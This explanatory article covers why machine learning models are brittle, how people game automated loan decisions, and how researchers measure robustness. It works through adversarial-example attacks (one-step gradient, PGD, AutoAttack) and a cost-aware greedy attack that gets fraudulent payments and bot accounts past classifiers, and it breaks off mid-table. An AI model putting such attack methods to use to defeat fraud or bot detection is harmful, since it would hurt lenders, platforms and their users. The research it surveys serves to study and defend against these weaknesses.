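# Brittle machine learning models and the gaming of automated decisions

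## What does it mean for a model to be brittle, and for someone to game it?

Banks, employers, schools and welfare offices use software to make or recommend decisions about people. The software starts from features, which are measured facts about a person, such as income, a test score or the number of phone calls made last month. It uses a formula to compute a score from the features, then compares the score with a threshold to reach a yes or a no.

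In a rule-based system, people write the formula themselves, as an eligibility checklist or a points table. In a learned model, a computer fits the formula to past cases so that the score predicts some outcome, such as repayment, as accurately as the data allow. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains how this changes what officials argue about. Officials who write a rule argue over which criteria should count and how heavily, while those who learn a rule from data argue mostly over the target, meaning the outcome to predict, and the computer then chooses the weights that predict it most accurately. A learned model can still be simpler than a rule-based system, since a weighted sum of three features can be learned and a tax code is rule-based.

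### A lender with two ways to decide

Imagine a lender that makes small personal loans and can use either kind of system. Its staff wrote the points table below, which has three inputs, each backed by a document. An applicant needs 60 points out of 100.

| Input | Document | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Payslips | 1 per $100, up to 40 |
| Time in current job | Employer's letter | 1 per month, up to 30 |
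| Missed repayments in the past two years | Credit report | 30, less 10 for each one |

Grace earns $2,200 a month, has been in her job for 14 months and has missed one repayment. She scores 22 + 14 + 20 = 56, and the lender turns her down.

The lender's other option is a learned model with several hundred inputs from the applicant's phone, such as how many calls she makes, when she makes them and how long they last, how many texts she sends and receives, and how regularly she tops up her phone credit. A computer fitted the model to past borrowers' phone records and whether they repaid. The model estimates the applicant's chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone above 80%, and Grace gets 77%.

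Grace and her lender are invented, but lenders of the second sort exist. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes "digital credit" products that have spread quickly through the developing world and turn data on phone use into a credit score, because past phone use predicts repayment.

The lender cares about whether Grace will pay the money back, but neither system can observe that because it lies in the future. The lender therefore relies on proxies, which are features that tend to go with the quality of interest but are distinct from it. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg examine when disclosure leads to gaming and describe a chain of such proxies. Recorded data stand in for the real feature (a payslip for actual earnings), the features stand in for an outcome (repayment on schedule), and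 the outcome stands in for whatever the lender ultimately wants, perhaps profit. Grace could interfere with the data by forging a payslip, or with the features by changing how she behaves, but she cannot change which outcome the lender chooses. Cofone and Strandburg add that a proxy is easier to exploit when it is more loosely tied to the real quality. The hour at which someone phones her sister, for example, is tied to future repayment more loosely than a record of missed repayments is.

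### Brittleness, and what counts as a small change

A model is brittle when its output changes a lot in response to an input change that is small or irrelevant to the quality being judged. Suppose Grace moves a dozen calls from late evening to lunchtime and the learned model's estimate jumps from 77% to 91%. Her finances haven't changed, so the jump is a sign of brittleness.

Every rule with a cut-off has people just below it, and for them a small change flips the decision however smooth the score is. Under the points table, for example, an applicant on 59 points needs only another $100 a month to be approved. This is different from brittleness, which concerns the score itself. In a brittle model, even people who start well short of the cut-off may be one small change away from crossing it.

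The word "brittle" also has an older, different use. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes automated rules as brittle because they leave no room for facts that nobody planned for. Its example is a state system for allocating home carers, in which a form asked about foot problems and an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee. The system was too rigid to take a relevant fact into account. Brittleness in learned models is nearly the opposite fault, since their outputs change when they should not. Hand-written rules are prone to rigidity, but whether they suffer less from the second fault is a separate question.

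Whether a change is small depends on how it is measured, and the obvious measures give different answers. Much of the research on image classifiers uses distance, allowing each pixel to change by no more than a fixed amount. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that few real attackers work under such a limit. Their best example is someone trying to get an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, which changes the pixels enormously, but viewers don't mind because they can still watch the match.

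Much like the pirate, Grace doesn't need to keep the change inconspicuous, because nobody will compare her old phone records with the new ones. She is limited by how much money, effort or risk the change requires. Sending forty extra texts and receiving forty extra texts are equally large changes in the data, but she can send them alone in an evening, while receiving them requires other people to do her forty favours. A small change can also be relevant to the decision. Going from no missed repayments to one is about the smallest numerical change the credit report allows, and it would be right for a model to react strongly to it.

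So whether a strong reaction is a mistake depends on the relevance of the change, and whether anyone will bother to exploit it depends on the cost. Distance determines neither, but it is the easiest of the three to write down, and much of the measurement uses it. A model can look very brittle by distance even though no applicant could afford the changes that alter its output. It can also look robust by distance when applicants can easily afford such changes.

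### Ordinary wobble and the worst case

One way to see how far Grace's score could move is to compute it from her phone use in several ordinary weeks. Some features rise and others fall, so their effects partly cancel, and the score might vary between 75% and 79%. If f(x) is the score for features x, and δ is a change to those features, this approach measures the typical size of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| for the changes that occur in ordinary life.

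Worst-case sensitivity is the largest difference in output, |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, that any change δ in an allowed set Δ can produce. It depends on which changes Δ allows, not on how likely they are, so a worst-case figure means very little unless Δ is also given.

Much of the literature applies the same idea to mistakes instead of scores. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) set out the standard version in *Adversaries With Incentives*. Let y be the right answer, let f(x) now stand for the model's decision, and let the loss ℓ be 1 when the model gets a case wrong and 0 otherwise. Ordinary error is the average of ℓ(y, f(x)) over the population. Worst-case error is the average of max ℓ(y, f(x + δ)), with the maximum taken over δ in Δ, so a case counts as an error if any allowed change would make the model fail on it. Some researchers replace the maximum with an average over likely changes, which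 is a milder standard. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail.

The lender should care about this difference because its usual test does not detect it. Before using the learned model, the lender's staff would count its errors on past borrowers left out of the fitting. Gilmer and colleagues warn that error on such data need not reveal the ways a model can fail under deliberate pressure. The test can miss these failures because none of the past borrowers was looking for the change that moves the score most.

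Real loan applicants probably fall somewhere in between. They change their inputs in a chosen direction rather than at random, but they can't search all of Δ.

### Gaming, improvement and sabotage

Gaming a decision means changing one's measured features to get a better result without changing the quality that the decision is about. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave this field its name, opens with an admissions example. Studies have found that the number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school. An admissions office could therefore use this number as a feature, and it would work well on historical data. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can buy books that nobody will read.

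This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

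Hardt and colleagues reserve "gaming" for conduct that is neither dishonest nor against the rules, while other writers include lying. Cofone and Strandburg, who take their categories from an earlier law article by Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, treat altered conduct (buying the books) and altered input (claiming to own them) as two strategies with the same aim. The wider definition suits the lender better, since it loses the same money whether a borrower staged her phone use or falsified it. But lying is often harder than altering conduct, because the lender can ask for documents or collect data from third parties. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that altered conduct is the main realistic worry.

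Some strategic behaviour improves the quality being assessed. One pupil may respond to an exam by learning the subject, and another by drilling only the question types that come up every year. Both raise their marks, but only the first knows the subject better. Cofone and Strandburg make the same point about credit, arguing that someone who learns that lenders value prompt payment and starts paying her debts on time has become a safer borrower, whatever her motive.

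We therefore can't distinguish gaming from improvement by a person's motive, and sometimes we can't by their action either. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. If the savings stay in the account, the saver is a better credit risk. If she borrows the money from a cousin and returns it after the lending decision, her balance has risen temporarily but she is no more likely to repay. The lender sees the same balance in both cases and can't tell them apart, at least until the repayments fall due.

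Gaming can also make a decision more accurate. An applicant who changes the name on a form to escape a model's racial bias has changed only an input to the model, so by definition she has gamed it. If she deserved the loan, the lender now makes the right decision. Cofone and Strandburg call this error correction and don't count it as socially undesirable. Any estimate of the harm from gaming has to leave such cases out, which is hard to do without knowing which applicants deserved approval.

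A saboteur is satisfied with any error the model makes, but someone gaming it wants a particular decision. Grace wants to be approved, which is an error only if she isn't creditworthy. Early research on learning against opponents often assumed a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues point out that this assumption fits college admissions badly, because both sides gain when a good college admits a good student.

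The assumption makes a measurable difference. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested an image classifier that sorts objects into ten types and had been trained to withstand attack. They used several opponents, who could all make the same limited changes to the picture. The classifier was right 79.8% of the time with no opponent, 45.5% against an opponent who gained from any mistake, and 69.9% on average against opponents who each wanted one specific wrong label for each type of object. Loan decisions differ from image classification, partly because a yes-or-no decision has only one possible wrong answer. The difference should still run in the same direction, because a saboteur would also try to get good borrowers rejected, which no borrower has any reason to do. Worst-case error therefore overstates the error that self-interested applicants would cause under the same limits.

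### The claim, and two reasons to doubt it

Intuitively, a brittle model should be easier to game. Gaming takes effort, and people do it when the better decision is worth more to them than that effort. If a small, easy change moves the score a long way, gaming takes less effort and more people will find it worthwhile.

Brittleness doesn't explain all gaming, though, as the attic of books shows. Parents would still game a perfectly smooth rule that added the same small amount of credit for every book, and the whole problem would be that the number of books is a loose proxy. The claim about brittleness is interesting only if brittleness makes gaming worse than loose proxies already do.

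One doubt is that simple rules are easy to read. Grace can see from the points table, without guessing, that she is four points short, and that four more months in her job or another $400 a month would get her the loan. Gilmer and colleagues note that it may also be possible to fool hand-written classifiers with constructed inputs, and they regard the whole phenomenon as a case of Goodhart's law. But applicants who know what to change may not be able to change it. Cofone and Strandburg mention that Canadian banks have had open criteria for assessing mortgage risk since 2008, and say that gaming has not followed because applicants can't readily fake income, employment and liquid assets. They make this point in passing and give no measurements.

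The other reason for doubt is that complex models are opaque, and Cofone and Strandburg are more emphatic about this one. A model with hundreds of features will contain some that are easy to alter, but they argue that altering one seldom achieves much, because the output depends on complicated combinations. The difficulty of gaming the model therefore depends on how hard it is to change many features together, perhaps without knowing the weights. They concede that models may be easier to game than people in two respects. A model always gives the same result for the same input, whereas a human interviewer may notice that all the candidates have started wearing suits and stop being impressed. One model also replaces many human decision makers, so a trick that works once works everywhere the model is used.

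Keeping a model secret also protects it less than it seems to. Hardt and colleagues observe that details leak, and that outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. Björkegren and colleagues report that manipulation became commonplace as phone-based lending grew, with borrowers learning which behaviours raised their credit limits. Those borrowers could game the model without understanding it, as long as they knew a few things that worked.

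The disagreement seems to depend on the word "coordinated". Cofone and Strandburg's argument is strong if shifting a complex model's output takes many difficult changes at once, but that may be false for a brittle model. Brittleness makes an effective change easier to carry out, but Grace would still have to find out which change works, and if the model is erratic enough, the trick that got her cousin a loan may not work for her.

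## Why do learned models react so strongly to small changes?

Most of what researchers know about brittleness comes from image classifiers, where they first studied it closely. These classifiers are neural networks, which pass an input through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of example images. The explanations of their brittleness are mostly about pixels, but part of the argument is arithmetic that holds for any weighted sum, including a credit score.

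### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network already labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, although they had expected a good network to ignore changes too small to alter what a photograph shows. With AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, which a person can hardly see. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

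They also compared these changes with random noise, using a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network with a test error of 1.5% got every training digit wrong after an average distortion of about 0.065. Random noise roughly 15 times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Tests with random noise alone would have made the network seem very robust.

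Digits that the team altered to fool one network often fooled others. Of those aimed at the network above, 20% also fooled a smaller one, though larger random noise caused that network no errors. A plain weighted sum of pixels, with no layers in between, was about as fragile as the networks, since a distortion of 0.062 was enough to make it get every digit wrong. Penalising large weights during training made the weighted sum sturdier but less accurate. Under the heaviest penalty, the distortion needed rose to 0.14 and the test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

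Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" of the space of possible images that random sampling would almost never hit. This suggests that the model is a very jagged function, but it doesn't explain why a weighted sum, which is about as smooth as a function can be, also reacts strongly to small changes.

### Small effects that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are fragile because they behave too much like weighted sums, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their nonlinearity. Suppose a score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights, and someone can change each input by at most ε. They raise the score the most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. Each change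 adds ε times the size of that input's weight, so the total gain is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|). This gain grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

The gain matters only relative to how much scores usually vary. Suppose a score is the sum of d independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. The variances add, so the score has a standard deviation of √d. Raising every input by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1 × d, which is 0.1 × √d of its standard deviations.

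| Number of inputs | Shift in the score | Standard deviation of the score | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 31.6 | 3.2 |

For a lender, the difference between the top and bottom rows is large. Many credit models add up their inputs on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default). If scores on that scale have a standard deviation of 1, small changes to the inputs would raise an applicant's predicted chance of repayment from 30% to 37% with ten inputs, and to 91% with a thousand. With ten inputs, only people already near the cut-off can cross it.

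If each input instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, however many inputs there are. For this simple score, the gap between the typical random shift and the worst case grows as √d.

The calculation rests on three assumptions, none of which holds exactly for real scores. One is that the inputs are independent. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.1, ordinary scores spread out much more, and the same push on 1,000 inputs moves the score by only about 0.3 standard deviations, no more than with ten independent inputs. Correlation can also make a model more sensitive. A model might use the difference between texts sent and texts received, which varies little among ordinary users if the two have a correlation of 0.9. Moving each by 0.1 in opposite directions shifts that difference by 0.45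 of its standard deviations, compared with 0.14 if they were independent.

The calculation also assumes equal weights. When a few inputs carry nearly all the weight, the score behaves as if it had only those inputs. Finally, the calculation assumes that the person can move every input. If Grace can move only 100 of the 1,000 inputs, the shift falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.3.

Cofone and Strandburg claim that altering one feature of a complex model seldom achieves much. That is correct here, since changing one input out of 1,000 moves the score by about 0.003 standard deviations. They also claim that coordinated changes are hard, but that depends on the effort required, which this arithmetic doesn't measure.

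To test whether neural networks react to small changes as weighted sums do, Goodfellow and his co-authors built an attack that is exact for weighted sums. It computes whether a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction, in one step. When each pixel moved by a quarter of its range, the error of a weighted sum trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The attack worked almost as well on a neural network trained on all ten digits, which got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Training on randomly perturbed digits helped little, leaving the error on attacked digits at 86% or more, while training on attacked digits brought it down to 17.9%.

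They contrasted this with a model whose score is high only near a stored example. The attack still caused errors in 55.4% of cases, but the model's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. Such models generalise poorly, though, and the team couldn't train deep versions that resisted attack and still fitted the data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are easy to perturb.

The claim that deep networks are nearly linear around each image has not held up so well. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for finding the pieces along a line between two inputs. It found that an image and its attacked copy lie on different pieces, with more bends along the direction of attack than along a random one. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but the summation argument doesn't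 require strict linearity. Small changes can still add up across bends as long as the score keeps moving in the same direction.

### Weak clues that predict well together

The arithmetic shows how far a score can move once the weights are set, but it doesn't explain why training would put weight on thousands of easily moved inputs when a few stable ones are available. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial dataset that shows why.

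Each case has a right answer, yes or no, with equal probability. One reliable feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the right answer 95% of the time. Each of d weak features follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at η when the answer is yes and at −η when it is no, where η is about 3/√d. With 900 weak features, η is 0.1, so each one has the right sign only 54% of the time.

The average of 900 such weak features still centres on 0.1, but its standard deviation is only 1/30, so its centre lies three standard deviations from zero. Its sign gives the right answer 99.87% of the time, well above the reliable feature's accuracy. If someone shifts every weak feature by 0.2 in the wrong direction, the average centres on −0.1 in the cases where it should centre on 0.1, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift would not change the reliable feature's sign,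 because +1 would become 0.8.

The best possible combination of the two kinds of evidence uses the reliable feature, but the weak features almost always determine the prediction. On the log-odds scale, the reliable feature contributes about 2.9, while the weak ones together typically contribute 18.

| Classifier (900 weak features) | Correct when nobody interferes | Correct after every weak feature shifts by 0.2 the wrong way |
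|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination | 99.95% | 0.6% |

For a lender, the reliable feature could be a clean repayment record, and the weak ones could be 900 phone habits, each slightly correlated with repayment. If the lender compares the three classifiers on past borrowers, it will choose the bottom one, which is the correct choice by the usual standard. More data wouldn't help, because the weak features do predict repayment.

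Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, using a simple classifier for handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, and leaving those pixels out made the classifier more robust but less accurate. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) reports doubts that the artificial dataset reflects real situations. It also points out that the shift may change the right answer, since the weak features now look just as they would in a case of the opposite kind. This second objection is weaker for lending, because whether Grace repays depends on facts about her that don't change when 900 of her phone habits do. Researchers also disagree about whether image classifiers have to give up accuracy to become robust, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that they don't.

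The assumption that the attacker can shift every weak feature also matters a great deal here. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) shows, for this same dataset, that holding even a fairly small number of features fixed makes the classifier more accurate under attack. With the numbers above, the average is right half of the time if the attacker can shift only half of the 900 features, and 84% of the time if the attacker can shift only a third of them.

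### The experiment with mislabelled photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such weak clues in real photographs. They use "feature" for any number computed from an input, such as a score for how furry an image looks. They code the right answer y as +1 or −1 and scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is clearly above zero on average. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the answer in ordinary data, but small changes to the inputs can reverse that relationship. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not favour robust ones.

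The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting pictures look like dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. The researchers trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right when the new labels were chosen at random. A network trained on the original photographs got 95.3%, and guessing would have given 10%.

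"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes training a network on pictures that had been slightly altered to make another network misclassify them, then labelled with the wrong class. In a harder version of the experiment, the wrong class followed a fixed rule, so every dog got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible content of these pictures would mislabel dogs and do badly on ordinary photographs, but the trained network still classified 43.7% of them correctly. The tiny alterations must therefore carry real information about what each class looks like to a network, and this information also applies to unaltered photographs.

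Researchers also trained a network to resist attacks, then rebuilt the photographs so that they contained, as far as possible, only the patterns this network used. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt photographs had some resistance too, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data.

Critics accepted the results more readily than the slogan that adversarial examples are features, not bugs. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of replies in the online journal *Distill*. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the alterations had introduced faint traces of robust features. He concluded that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. That share is substantial, but most of the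 effect remains. The fixed-rule version is harder to explain this way, because its robust features point towards the wrong answer.

In another reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) questioned what counts as a non-robust feature, considering cases where a feature meets the definition by combining a robust clue with a useless one that is easy to change. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition includes such mixtures, but argue that a network trained on them would not have generalised as theirs did.

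Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) makes the objection that has held up best. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Training a new network on these examples, with their wrong labels, taught it almost nothing about ordinary photographs. The examples exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues allow for this in their paper, saying that non-robust features are one cause of the weakness and that there may be others.

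### Inputs that go with the outcome by accident

A non-robust feature really is correlated with the answer, at least in data from the same source. Models also rely on inputs that are correlated with the outcome only by accident in the training data.

A measurement can correlate with repayment by chance. Suppose the lender has records of 2,500 past borrowers and 1,000 phone measurements, all irrelevant to repayment. Each measurement will typically show a correlation with repayment of about 0.02, positive or negative, and for about 45 of them the correlation will exceed 0.04 in either direction. These coincidences look the same in the data as weak but genuine predictors, so training gives them weight too. Tsipras and colleagues note that brittle pixel features can also arise from noise when the training set is finite. The problem is fairly simple to fix, because chance correlations shrink as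 the data grow, and a test on borrowers left out of the fitting will show that they have no predictive value.

An unobserved common cause is harder to detect. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) give a lending example in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. Income may directly affect whether someone repays, while education may predict repayment only because socioeconomic background affects both. In their model, the outcome depends on the causal features and an unobserved variable, which also produces the other features, called spurious. A classifier trained on past borrowers will use both kinds of feature, and testing it on other past borrowers will show that both help. But if an applicant takes a course only because the lender's formula rewards it, her background doesn't change, and under the paper's assumptions her chances of repaying don't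 either.

Sometimes the common cause is specific to when or where the data was collected. Suppose the lender made all its past loans just after a harvest. Farmers who'd had a good year made large phone top-ups and also repaid their loans. Large top-ups will predict repayment throughout the data, including among the borrowers the lender held back for testing. By the following spring a large top-up may mean very little, but the model will still raise a borrower's score for one.

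These accidents explain why a score responds to changes that are irrelevant to repayment, while the summation argument explains why it responds strongly to small ones. A borrower gaming the score gains little by changing a single accidental input with a modest weight, but the effects of hundreds of them, each with a small weight, add up just as those of genuine weak clues do. Since these inputs have nothing to do with repayment, she can change them without changing her finances.

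### Which explanations compete

The 2013 and 2014 accounts do conflict on the shape of the function. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, a change that fooled a network would tend to stop working when pushed a little further, and the same change would rarely fool two networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors altered one digit by varying amounts along the direction of attack and found that wrong answers persisted over a wide range. They also found that when a deep network and a simple weighted sum both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

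The summation and non-robust-feature explanations are compatible. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, small changes add up across weights that are useful for prediction. Researchers still disagree about whether the sensitivity comes from patterns in the data or from quirks of the individual network. The most direct recent evidence comes from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which tries to measure how much each contributes.

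They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and four copies that differed only in their random starting weights. They attacked the original and checked whether the altered photographs also moved the average output of the copies. A score near 1 means the copies responded as if the photograph had really changed class, which points to a pattern in the data, while a score near 0 means their output barely changed, which points to a quirk of the original. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 and so probably exploited quirks. Its last column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

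| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Likely quirks, ordinary training | Likely quirks, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Very small attacks mostly exploit quirks, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that any network trained on the same data would pick up. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. With a stricter limit of 0.01, only 23.1% of the smallest attacks on the ordinary network count as quirks, and Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp line between the two. The distinction still matters in practice, because sharpness-aware training removed many of the quirks but left the data patterns as easy to manipulate as before. Quirks are also fragile. When the team built attacks to avoid fooling the copies, random flips, crops and colour changes restored the right label in about 86%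 of cases, whereas ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

This also helps explain an older result. Goodfellow and his co-authors combined twelve networks, hoping that individual quirks would average out. An attack designed against the whole group still caused errors 91.1% of the time, and one designed against a single member did so 87.9% of the time. Both attacks made large changes to the inputs, and at that size the networks probably share most of their weaknesses.

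The source of the weakness affects whether a trick that worked for Grace's cousin will also work for Grace, at another lender, or after the model is retrained. If the lender's score is a plain weighted sum, the same change to the same inputs adds the same amount to everyone's score, so the trick will work for Grace. If the trick relies on a real pattern in the data, it will probably survive retraining and may work at a rival lender with similar records. If it relies on a quirk, it could stop working at the next retraining, before many people have heard of it.

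The 2026 percentages can't be assumed to apply to lending, because Crawford and colleagues worked with ResNets, a network design from 2016, on small photographs and pictures of house numbers. The proportion of quirks to real patterns could be quite different in a model of phone records or a language model that reads job applications. The arithmetic of weighted sums, however, applies to a credit score without further experiment. Theoretical work on image networks also continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) refers to the earlier theories as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

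## How brittle are current models when it is measured?

Researchers measure brittleness in two ways. Some search for the most damaging change they can find, and have tested image classifiers, fraud detectors and, in one case, a program that plays the board game Go this way. Others make a harmless change, such as rewording a question, and count how many answers change. Most tests of language models use rewording. In both kinds of test, the researchers alter the inputs themselves, and no real decision, such as whether someone gets a loan, depends on the result.

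### Images

To measure robust accuracy, a tester sets a limit on how much each pixel may change. The usual limit is 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range, for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes. A program searches within that limit for an altered version of each test picture that the classifier gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered and for which the search finds no such version.

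Measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack, because a weak attack misses failures that exist. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors is quick but fairly easy to withstand. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, each in the direction that currently raises the error, and after every step it brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit. The usual standard is now AutoAttack, published by Croce and Hein in 2020, which runs four different attacks and counts the model as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that most of the earlier figures were over ten points too high. Even a 50-step PGD attack can overstate a model's robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025),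 the same network kept 51.31% accuracy under that attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its 2020 edition included a network with ordinary training that correctly labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.00% under attack. More recent image models do little better unless they are trained to resist attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without this training to below 10%. It also repeats a criticism that AutoAttack can alter pictures enough to make the tampering easy to detect.

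The best scores come from models trained to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 such models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The newest of the 186 dates from 2024, so the leaders have not changed since then.

| Test set | Largest change per pixel | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
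| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about nine points since late 2020, when it was 65.87%. Changes that move no pixel by more than about 3% of its range still make the leading models misclassify roughly a fifth of the pictures they would otherwise get right. Their robust accuracy is well above the average for the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the comparison, which is 53.44%.

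### Adversarial training and its price

All 186 models went through adversarial training, which repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. For each picture, search within the limit, usually with PGD, for the change that raises the network's error the most.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the error on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Move to the next batch and search afresh, because a change that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

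Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of ℓ(y, f_θ(x)). Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the maximum of ℓ(y, f_θ(x + δ)) over every δ in Δ. This is the worst-case error defined earlier, except that ℓ is now a smooth measure of error, so the computer can follow its slope.

With ten PGD steps, the search in the second step makes each adjustment of the weights take about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. A one-step search takes much less computation but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* includes a network trained that way at 8/255 that got 84.89% of ordinary pictures right but 0.00% under AutoAttack, so testing it only on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the failure.

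Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average the robust models scored 7.59 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, a version of the small-photograph test with a hundred classes. About half of the designs had no published ordinary score, so he used a close relative's. With exact matches only, the gaps are 7.92, 8.52 and 13.96 points. The ordinary scores come from published papers and model collections rather than fresh runs, so the exact gaps are a little uncertain. The gap to the best ordinary model is wider, averaging 12.01 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.88 on ImageNet, but it also reflects differences in design and amount of data.

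Robust training lowers ordinary accuracy more when it guards against larger changes to the input. With one fast training method, raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 took ordinary accuracy from 89.02% to 79.81%, while robust accuracy at the matching limit fell from 76.14% to 42.43%. Robustness has nearly always come with lower ordinary accuracy so far, but researchers dispute whether it has to, and these results don't settle the question. In two of the four tests, a robust model beat its matched ordinary one, by about 0.4 points at most.

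### Credit and fraud records

Grace is limited by the cost of her changes, not their size, so a per-feature limit borrowed from image research is a poor guide to what she could do. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) instead gives each feature change a dollar cost and adds up the costs. Its attack starts from a real record, tries every change to a single feature, keeps the one that moves the score furthest per dollar, and repeats until the decision flips or the budget runs out. The attack needs the model's scores but not its weights.

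They tried this on about 600,000 payment transactions and about 3,400 Twitter accounts. For the transactions, the attacker could change the card type, the email domain and the device. For the Twitter accounts, the owner of a bot could buy older accounts, likes and retweets. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three kinds of model.

| Limit on the attacker | Fraudulent payments | Twitter bots |
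|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget ($10 for payments, $1,000 for bots) | 45.3% | 80.2% |
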